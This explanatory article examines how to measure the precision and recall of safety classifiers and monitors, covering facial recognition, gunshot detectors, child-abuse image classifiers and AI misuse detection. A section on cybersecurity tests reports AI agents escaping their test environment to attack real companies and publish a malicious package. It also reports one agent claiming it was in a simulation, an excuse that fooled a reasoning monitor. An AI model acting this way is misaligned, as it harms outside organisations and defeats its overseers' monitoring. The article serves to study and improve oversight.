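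When Mayor Eric Adams announced the programme, he predicted that all the city's turnstiles would one day detect whether a rider had a gun, CBS News reported. At the pilot's false-positive rate, a million riders passing through them would set off about 43,000 false alerts.

### Live facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist and alerts officers to likely matches. London's Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The cameras led to 962 arrests over the same year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

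The 0.0003% is a share of faces. Deployment records cited by SE Londoner give the share of alerts that were false, which was 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. Both kinds of figure are true, but they are useful to different people. A passer-by who isn't on the watchlist may want to know their chance of being flagged by mistake. An officer about to stop somebody needs to know the chance that the alert is wrong, which was more than a thousand times higher.

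A facial recognition system deployed at Oxford Circus in early 2020 scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight matches, only one of them correct, according to The Verge Today's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. The false matches made up less than 0.1% of the faces scanned but seven-eighths of the matches.

| | Oxford Circus, 2020 | All London deployments, 2024–25 |
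|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 8,600 | more than 3 million |
| False alerts | 7 | 10 |
| Share of faces that set off a false alert | 0.08% | 0.0003% |
| Share of alerts that were false | 87.5% | about 0.56% |

The 2020 system misidentified seven out of eight people it flagged, yet the police could have described it as wrong about fewer than one face in a thousand.

The later figures also show that precision can be high even when targets are rare. Ten false alerts made up 0.56% of the total, which implies about 1,800 alerts, so the system correctly matched roughly one face in 1,700. At Oxford Circus it correctly matched one in 8,600. Correct matches per face rose about fivefold while false alerts per face fell about 250-fold, so the drop in false alerts accounts for most of the improvement in precision. These ratios are rough because there were only eight matches in 2020. Precision is high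 now because the false-positive rate is far below the rate of correct matches. A classifier for rare misuse would need a similar margin to be as precise.

A correct match does not always lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a group that campaigns against the technology, says that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Police may also put someone on a watchlist to check that they are obeying court conditions. The published numbers roughly fit the group's description. The Metropolitan Police later gave a slightly different count of 12 false alerts for "last year", which would imply about 2,100 alerts, so the 962 arrests come to about half of all alerts. The system's precision is therefore over 99% if an alert counts as correct when it identifies the right person, but about 50% if it must also lead to an arrest. Neither figure measures recall, because the system produces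 no alert when it fails to recognise a wanted person.

Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were Black. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were Black and everyone ran the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about one time in 18. If a quarter were Black, this would happen about one time in 2,400. Ten cases can therefore be enough to show a large difference.

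### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones. A model card is a short document that describes how developers built and tested a model, what it is for and where it fails. Model cards are standard elsewhere in AI, but this was the first for such a classifier, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which makes free software for online safety teams. Earlier that year, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen abuse images. Their makers published so little about performance that safety teams set thresholds wrongly and sometimes stopped using the tools.

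OpenAI evaluated its classifier offline, on labelled images, and online, on images that people uploaded. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main American reporting hub for such material, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases. Offline tests are better for measuring recall because the researchers know which images are abusive, including the ones the classifier misses, while online tests are better for measuring precision because they use the real mix of harmful and harmless images. ROOST notes that the card explains why precision on a set of test images "can look very different on real-world traffic".

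The headline result came from images uploaded to ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The second estimate follows from the first. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, its precision was 10%. The new one would flag 520 images, about 100 of them abusive, so its precision would be about 19%. Whatever the starting numbers, finding the same number of abusive images with 0.52 times as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

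This is a worthwhile gain, because reviewers look at far fewer harmless images for each abusive one they find. But we can't tell from the ratio alone how precise either tool is. Precision could have risen from 1% to 1.9%, or from 50% to 96%. The old tool's precision cannot have been much above 52%, because the new tool's would then exceed 100%. Finding the same number of abusive images also doesn't show that either tool finds most of them, since both could miss the same half.

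In offline tests, the classifier's recall varied widely by racial group. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Reviewers who checked only the flagged images would not discover this gap, because they would be measuring precision, which leaves out missed images. According to ROOST, the card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

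Rodriguez and colleagues still judge the card a real advance for child safety, because people can only work on a gap they know about. They want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. They say no one can tell whether competing classifiers do better, since their makers publish no comparable figures, and they expect similar biases elsewhere. They conclude that Black children may be less protected if the test images resemble the real ones, but warn that American racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. The assessment comes from outside OpenAI but is not fully independent of the launch, because one of its writers, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into its review software.

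### How staged review raises precision

Organisations that want to use OpenAI's classifier must have a way to review flagged images and report them. This is staged review, in which a fast classifier scans everything and a slower, more careful check is applied only to what the classifier flagged. The second check is much easier because its base rate is the precision of the first stage.

The first example had a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose a larger AI model rereads the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. People then read the conversations it kept, and keep 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

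| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Kept by the second model | 70 | 200 | 26% |
| Kept by human reviewers | 67 | 2 | 97% |

No single stage is exceptionally accurate, but together they reach 97% precision, and people read 270 conversations instead of 10,077. However, recall drops from 78% to 67% because the later stages discard some harmful cases that the first classifier flagged. They also can't recover the 22 it missed.

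The example also assumes that the second model is as accurate on flagged conversations as on any others, which is optimistic. The harmless conversations that the first classifier flags tend to be difficult ones, such as a novelist's description of a poisoning or a security researcher's question about malware, and the second model may misclassify them too. If it wrongly flags 20% of them instead of 2%, about 2,000 harmless conversations remain and precision after the second stage is 3.4% instead of 26%. A second stage helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, for example because it has access to an account's whole history. Developers therefore need to measure its error rates on conversations that the first stage has flagged.

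A developer can also block whatever either of two checks flags, which raises recall instead of precision. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the prompt and a safety model that checks the images. In a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images, 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules, according to an automated grader. The prompt check caught 77.2% of the 685 and the image check caught 87.3%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27 images. If OpenAI had blocked an image only when both checks flagged it, it would have caught 469 of the 685, or 68%. The two checks shared some blind spots, since only about 20 bad images would have passed both if their misses had been unrelated.

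The card's summary figure is the share of all generated images that were either harmless or blocked. It was 99.1% for the standard mode and 99.2% for a "thinking" mode that reasons before it draws. Yet the checks missed 12.5% of the forbidden images in thinking mode, about three times the share in standard mode. A lower base rate hid this drop in recall, because only 6.7% of all images generated in thinking mode were forbidden, against 22% in standard mode. The two modes were about equally safe for users on these prompts, but the checks themselves did worse in thinking mode. OpenAI says that the prompts do not represent normal traffic, and the results table does not include the number of harmless images that the checks blocked, so readers cannot calculate the checks' precision from it.

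### Why precision does not carry over to another service

Three companies tried OpenAI's abuse-image classifier before its release, and Newsroom America reports a result from each. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes videos from text prompts, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

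The figures of 72%, 25% and 90% measure different things. SafetyKit's is a form of recall and cannot be compared with the other two. Those are closer to precision, but fal counted only high-confidence flags, which should be right more often, and invideo AI counted bans, which depend on its rules as well as on the images.

Even if both companies had used the same threshold and the same definition of a correct flag, the same classifier could have produced results this different. At 72% precision there are about 2.6 correct flags for each wrong one, and at 25% there is one correct flag for every three wrong ones. If recall and the false-positive rate were the same at both companies, abuse material would have to be about eight times as common at fal to explain the difference. That is quite possible for two services with different products and users.

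False-positive rates can also vary between services because their harmless traffic differs. A classifier for abuse images is more likely to wrongly flag images on a site where parents share beach photos of their children than on one where shops upload pictures of furniture. Precision also depends on which safeguards run before the classifier. Many services first use hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. OpenAI does this for uploads to its own products. Removing known images first is sensible, but it lowers the base rate among the remaining images, so the classifier's precision on them will be lower than if it had run alone.

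A police trial of facial recognition on London's railways had the same problem. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That false match rate per face is about as good as the Metropolitan Police's, but the Metropolitan Police made roughly one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned. At that rate, the rail trial would have produced about 160 arrests. The low error rate per face did not predict this difference, which could come from the watchlist, the stations or how officers responded.

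François and colleagues propose that a trusted organisation keep a secure collection of verified abuse images and test every developer's classifier on it. This would make recall much easier to compare and would let developers check for gaps between groups of children without possessing the images. The results could not predict a particular service's precision. To estimate that, the service has to run the classifier on its own traffic and have people check a random sample of the flags at the threshold it plans to use.

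A company has to measure precision repeatedly, because it changes over time even if the classifier doesn't. Suppose a classifier raises 78 correct flags and 500 wrong ones in a month, and deters half of the harmful users. The next month it raises 39 correct flags and still about 500 wrong ones, so its precision falls from 13.5% to about 7%. A manager who watched only precision would wrongly conclude that the classifier had got worse.

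## How can a developer find out what its safeguards miss?

A developer can measure a classifier's precision by having people read the conversations it flags. To measure recall, the developer also has to know how many harmful conversations the classifier missed, and normally nobody reads the unflagged ones. The developer can look for misses by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, planting test cases, or running a stronger classifier over the same traffic. None of these methods finds anything in traffic that nobody thinks to check, and in 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had overlooked two large bodies of traffic.

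### Why reviewed cases overstate recall

If a developer counts only the harmful conversations that reviewers confirmed among the flags, it leaves out every one that the classifier missed. The classifier that flags 78 of the 100 harmful conversations in a million would then appear to have a recall of 100% instead of 78%. Complaints and tips from outside correct this only slightly. If they reveal four of the missed conversations, recall appears to be 95% (78 out of 82). If they revealed four that a classifier flagging only 20 of the 100 had missed, its recall would still appear to be 83% (20 out of 24).

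Medical researchers call this verification bias. If only patients who test positive for a cancer have a biopsy, the study omits the tumours the test missed, and the test looks more sensitive than it is.

If a developer trains its next classifier only on confirmed flags, the new classifier learns to recognise what the old one already caught and can miss the same things. Reviewers can also cause misses by dismissing correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains its models), but reviewers sometimes dismissed those flags as false positives. The flawed environments then stayed in use for longer than they should have. Developers looking for misses should therefore recheck some dismissed flags.

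### Reading a sample of the unflagged traffic

The direct way to find what safeguards miss is to have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. But if 22 of almost a million conversations are harmful, reviewers will read about 45,000 on average for each harmful one they find.

A stratified sample reduces the work. The developer sorts conversations into groups by classifier score, reads a larger share of the conversations in groups where misses are most likely, and uses the sample to estimate the total number of misses in each group. The example below starts from a real flag rate, but its other numbers are invented. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a shadow deployment of a newer version of Anthropic's filters, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic, or 500 conversations in a million.

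| Group | Conversations | Read by people | Harmful ones found | Estimated harmful total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 78 | 78 |
| Scored just below the threshold | 9,500 | 1,900 | 3 | 15 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers read one in five conversations in the middle group, so each harmful one they found there counts as five. The estimated total is 93 harmful conversations, so the estimated recall is 78 out of 93, or 84%. If there were 22 harmful conversations among all the unflagged ones, and the reviewers had instead picked their 3,900 at random, ignoring score, there is a more than 90% chance that they would have found none of the 22.

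The zero in the bottom row is the weak point, because a sample can contain no harmful conversations even when the group it came from does. If a share p of a group is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, which is close to 3 ÷ n (the "rule of three"). Here it is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%, which is about 1,485 of the 990,000 conversations. If the group contained that many misses, recall would be 78 out of 1,578, or about 5%.

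The sample therefore can't show whether the classifier is good or terrible. Finding just one harmful conversation among the 2,000 would add 495 to the estimated number of harmful conversations and cut the estimated recall from 84% to 13%. To show that the bottom group contains no more than about 20 harmful conversations, reviewers would have to read almost 150,000 conversations from that group and find no harmful ones. A strong AI model could do that reading and pass the suspicious ones to people, but the result would then depend on what the model misses.

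Reviewers can also look for misses when a developer changes its classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a flag rate of 0.05% for its new system, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. At these rates, on the same million conversations, the earlier version would flag at least 3,300 that the new one lets through. Most of these are probably false alarms, which the new version was meant to reduce, but the lower flag rate could equally come from missing more harmful conversations. Reading a few hundred of the conversations that only one version flags would show whether the new version has fewer false alarms or more misses.

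All of this requires stored conversations, and some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic retains none. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these customers that entered public beta in November 2026. It looks for misuse spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud. Anthropic would need the customer's cooperation to review a random sample of what the system did not flag.

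Social media companies such as Facebook and YouTube have for years used random samples to estimate prevalence, the share of views that show forbidden content, and they publish the results. Reviewers label a random sample of views, whether or not any system flagged the content. Since the sample doesn't depend on the classifier, a company can't lower the estimate simply by detecting less. Counting views also gives more weight to posts that many people saw.

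An AI developer could publish the same estimate for conversations, but it would work best for common kinds of misuse. If ten conversations in 10,000 break a rule, a sample of 50,000 will contain about 50 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%. If only one in 10,000 does, the sample will contain about five, and the true rate could be from a third of the estimate to more than double. Counting conversations also measures harm less well than counting views does, because one answer about a weapon may do more harm than thousands of rude ones.

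### Planting test cases

A developer can also send its own harmful requests through the live service and count how many the safeguard catches. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags.

Anthropic tested a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons on synthetic exchanges that it knew to be harmful or harmless. The classifier judged all the harmless exchanges correctly and caught almost 95% of the harmful ones. Such exchanges serve as an ordinary test set when scored outside the live service. A developer that sent them through the service would also learn whether the classifier runs on that route, whether its flag reaches a reviewer and how long the reviewer takes.

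Planted cases are a better test of coverage than of recall. If a developer sends a single obviously forbidden request through one of its products and nothing happens, it knows that the safeguard there is broken. For recall, planted cases have the same limit as any test set, because they cover only the requests that the testers thought of.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to have a frontier model check every conversation. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction, such as one asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, its priority for human review and whether Claude refused. It also gives its reason in one sentence.

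The method takes little extra compute because Claude has just processed the conversation and the system still holds the intermediate results in memory. Claude only has to process the instruction and generate a few words, whereas a separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation. Assessments should also improve with each new model, since the same model conducts the conversation and assesses it.

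To measure recall, Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with a stronger classifier, a model that they had instructed to look for potentially harmful conversations. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. (The earlier examples borrowed the 78% and the 1% as if they were true error rates.)

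The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier. It equals recall only if that classifier finds every harmful conversation and flags nothing else. The table below assumes that the stronger classifier's flags are all correct but that it misses some harmful conversations. In the worst case, self-assessment misses all of those too, and in the best case it catches them all.

| Recall of the stronger classifier | Lowest possible recall of self-assessment | Highest possible recall |
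|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 78% |
| 95% | 74% | 79% |
| 80% | 62% | 82% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |

The comparison is therefore informative if the stronger classifier catches nearly all harmful conversations. Only people can establish whether it does, by reading a sample of the conversations it did not flag. The false-positive rate has a similar weakness if Anthropic calculated it against the same classifier, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment caught would count as a false positive.

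Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. A comparison with an existing classifier would not have counted these cases. One likely reason self-assessment found them is that a classifier built for a listed harm is not designed to detect unlisted ones, while Claude is asked a general question about safety. The finding is good evidence that the other methods were missing substantial misuse, but calculating their recall would require knowing how much remained undetected even after self-assessment.

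### When two classifiers miss the same things

Two classifiers that agree closely may have the same weaknesses. Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations, 50 in plain language and 50 in a cipher, and each classifier catches 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the ciphered ones. Each has a true recall of 50%. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, the second classifier will catch about 41 of the 50 conversations that the first catches. A developer who used the first classifier's catches to test the second would therefore estimate the second's recall at about 82%.

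Self-assessment may be especially prone to this. O'Shei (2026) objects in a blog post, *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, that the model judges an exchange it has just taken part in. A small separate classifier understands less, but it has not already been persuaded by the jailbreak that got Claude to answer. If Claude still accepts the user's story when it assesses the exchange, it may pass its own answer as harmless. O'Shei does not test how often this happens. The misuse that self-assessment discovered shows that its blind spots differ at least partly from those of Anthropic's other systems. O'Shei expects developers to keep both self-assessment and separate classifiers.

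As in staged review, the second detector should make different mistakes from the first. It could be a model from another company, or a system that uses payment records or network traffic instead of the text. Payment records may reveal, for example, that a fraudster who disguised every message opened 40 accounts with the same card.

### Eleven months without filters

A classifier cannot detect harmful content in traffic it never runs on. Anthropic disclosed such a gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The company first deployed models with classifiers that block biological weapons content in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic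 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. No record of dangerous requests reached any reviewer, so somebody would have had to search the raw transcripts to find one later. A chart of flags from these platforms would have shown zero whether or not contractors had made dangerous requests.

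Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to build a weapon. It thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer. The great majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

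When Anthropic introduced these safeguards, it committed to monitoring whether they were sufficient. Yet in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, it did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it judged the risk from its models to be very low while the gap was still open. It has since raised that estimate from very low to low. It also says that finding this gap makes it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about.

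Planted test cases would have exposed the problem quickly. Red-teamers were sending harmful biological requests through the same platforms during those months, but their job was to test the models, and evidently nobody was checking whether the classifiers responded.

Anthropic also learned of a second failure on the platforms without help from a monitor. In April 2026 somebody outside the company sent a tip, and Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic responded quickly, containing the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects such problems.

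### What the search afterwards could rule out

To find out what had happened during the eleven months, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent through the platforms for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming and 62 did not.

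Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The only doubt about the 62 is whether the readers judged them correctly. For the 378 red-teaming transcripts, finding no misuse in a sample of 30 leaves open a rate of up to 3 ÷ 30, or 10%, by the rule of three. That would be about 38 transcripts. An exact calculation that accounts for there being only 378 transcripts gives an upper limit of 34, or 9%. The true number may well be zero, but the sample alone cannot establish that.

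The sampled group also matters because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous material, which would have given a malicious person in that role an excuse for every request. Anthropic itself names the role as a way for such a person to gain access. Reading the remaining 348 transcripts would have removed the sampling uncertainty and taken little work compared with scanning 133 million exchanges. It would still be hard to tell a malicious red-teamer from an honest one, because both would send the same kinds of request.

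The 10% limit also applies only to transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, and the scan missed some. If Anthropic's red-teaming records show which sessions were supposed to ask about biological weapons, it could estimate the scan's recall from the share of those sessions that Sonnet 5 flagged. Flagging 378 of 400 such sessions would be reassuring, but flagging 378 of 4,000 would mean that the scan missed more than 90% of them.

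The episode measures only the filters' coverage, which was zero on these platforms for eleven months. Anthropic found no clear misuse, but estimating the filters' effect would require comparison with a similar group of people who had the filters on. The public is not a similar group, because the contractors had employers, had gone through some vetting and were mostly doing assigned tasks.

The harm is also too rare to measure this way. Even if one person in 50,000 wanted to build a biological weapon, a group of 50,000 would have about a 37% chance of containing no such person. Finding no weapon-maker among the contractors is therefore close to the expected result with or without filters, and it doesn't show how much the filters would hinder a determined attacker elsewhere.

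The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. They may have no such gaps, or they may not have looked for them. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly to prompt other developers to check.

### Agents that attacked real companies during tests

The second body of overlooked traffic came from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its own AI agents. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs them without its usual safeguards to measure what the model can do, so safety depends on keeping the model inside the test environment.

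On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of such an environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts, and within another day it had found three incidents (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

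In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

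Anthropic found these incidents after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". In six of them, a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The 141,006 figure does not show how many runs went online. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary by an AI blogger, misreads it as the number of times that Claude had open, unintended access to the internet.

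Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which helps to explain why earlier checks missed them. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling, though good for estimating how often common events happen, is a poor way to catch a handful of serious ones. A random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a sample of 10% would have had a 47% chance.

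Anthropic (2026) later disclosed that its first search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, because it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator preparing its own investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. This incident went unnoticed for seven months, more than twice as long as the earliest of the first three, which dated from April.

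Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four known incidents again is a useful check on the scan. But with only four cases, a scan that catches just 47% of such incidents would still find them all about one time in 20. The four were also similar, since they all came from one partner's evaluations, and the scan's designers already knew about them. Other kinds of incidents might be harder to find.

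Counting victims' complaints would not have revealed the incidents either. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations from the first review, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Network logs might have shown the intrusions at the time. Anthropic's first reply to lawmakers did not address whether anyone had collected or reviewed such logs, so they asked again in a follow-up letter published by the office of US Representative Casar.

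Anthropic also ran the three original incidents through its current safeguards. It reports that its new live monitors catch this behaviour reliably and that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents. The classifiers that supervise Claude when it works as an autonomous coding agent would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the fact would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worries Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had argued repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also accepted that reasoning.

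This is a real case of a shared blind spot, and it supports O'Shei's worry, though it involves a different kind of monitor. The monitor's input included enough information to judge what Mythos 5 was doing, but it also included the model's excuse. A monitor given only the actions and the network traffic would have had less context but might have done better. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often either kind would fail.

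### Why counts of bans and reports cannot show a trend

Most developers publish counts of what they caught. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) states that it submitted 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026. Hash matching against known abuse images led to 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown images led to 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. (These categories add up to 14,825, and the page does not explain the other 254.)

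The number of reports depends on how much abuse material people upload, on the share of uploads that the company checks and on the share of the material there that it detects. A change in the total could come from any of these. Here is an invented case in which reports rise from 500 to 600:

| | Abusive uploads | Share detected | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
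| Second half-year, if misuse rose | 1,200 | 50% | 600 |
| Second half-year, if detection improved | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Second half-year, if misuse fell and detection improved a lot | 750 | 80% | 600 |

In the last row, uploads fall by a quarter while reports rise by a fifth. Splitting the reports by detection method, as Anthropic does, narrows the possible explanations a little. If classifier reports jump in the month a new classifier is introduced, the cause is probably better detection. But matches with known images can also rise without any change in users' behaviour, because the lists of image fingerprints grow.

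Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months, but this count is even harder to interpret. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking any of several policies, including its rules on where it offers its services, so the total includes both people who caused harm and people who were only in an unsupported country. Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which gives some evidence about wrongful bans but none about people the company should have banned and did not. Case studies do not show how many such people there are, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents the most notable operations the company disrupted and says that they are not typical.

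Comparing companies by the counts they report can be misleading, because a developer that detects little has little to report. The same is true of serious incidents, because the law requires a company to report them only once it knows about them, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out. Anthropic had four incidents to disclose because it reviewed its old evaluation transcripts, and a company that never looked could truthfully have said that it knew of none.

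A developer has to hold either misuse or detection fixed to tell which one has changed. It could publish prevalence estimates from random samples, or keep an old classifier running in the background after a new one replaces it. If the old classifier, with the same threshold and on the same share of traffic, flags 20% more confirmed abuse images per million uploads than it did six months earlier, such uploads have probably become more common. If its count stays flat while the new classifier's reports climb, detection has more likely improved, unless uploaders have learned to get past the old classifier.

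## What do false alerts cost, and who pays?

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it miss fewer harmful requests but also produces more false flags. Each false flag can waste a reviewer's time or deny a legitimate user an answer, and the developer may hardly notice. Auditors in Chicago and New York measured some of these effects for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. AI developers have published much less about the effects of their own false flags.

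### What police found when they answered alerts

Chicago's police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examines the outcome officers recorded for each alert and the stops linked to these alerts. The city's emergency centre gives every incident an event number, which officers are supposed to write on the report of any stop they make, so the auditors searched the stop reports for numbers that matched the alerts.

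Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 alerts, and 4,556 of these outcomes indicated a gun crime. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with an outcome. The 10.9% figure may be fairer, because the 8,346 alerts without an outcome may largely be the same records as the 8,379 that were marked as duplicates but that the auditors had kept.

About 2% of the alerts, or 1,056, matched a stop report. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those alerts. They patted somebody down in 825 of the 1,056 incidents and recovered a gun in 152 of the 1,056, or about one in seven.

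These counts are probably too low, because officers did not always record the right number. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert. The auditors read 72 of them and found ten in which officers were not responding to a particular alert but cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for how they handled it. In one case, officers stopped a man who had shown them his middle finger while crossing the street. They saw a heavy object in his pocket, cited the many alerts nearby as a reason to think it might be a gun, and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest. If the sample is typical, about 190 of the 1,366 stops rested partly on the number of alerts in the area. A false alert can therefore affect residents long after officers have left the scene, because it adds to the count that helps justify later stops.

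According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, officers answered 940 alerts of possible shootings in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), ruled out 47 (5%) and could not determine whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings. Over the eight months that the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

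Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unsettled alert and 20 minutes on each one they ruled out, for a total of about 427 hours that month. This assumes one officer per alert, so the total doubles if two went. The police replied that officers already on patrol answer the alerts, so nobody works overtime. That keeps the cost out of the budget, but officers answering alerts are unavailable for other calls. This could slow dispatching, as Topper and Ferrazares found in Chicago.

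Without the alerts, the police might not have learned of 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, because nobody had called the emergency number about them. For each of these 33 shootings, officers spent about 13 hours on other alerts that they could not confirm.

ShotSpotter's contract gave the company no reason to avoid false alerts. It required the company to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire, and the score was the number of alerts divided by the sum of alerts and known misses, so a false alert counted as a detection. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90%.

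### Does missing evidence mean a false alert?

SoundThinking, which owns ShotSpotter, contends that the New York audit focused on the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reports. The main defence of the system is that a lack of evidence does not prove that nobody fired a gun. New York's police made a similar argument to the auditors.

An unconfirmed alert may still have been real gunfire, because a revolver does not eject its cartridge cases and a gunman can drive away before anyone looks out of the window. Officers ruled out gunfire for only 5% of June's alerts, so ShotSpotter's precision that month could have been anywhere from 13% to 95%.

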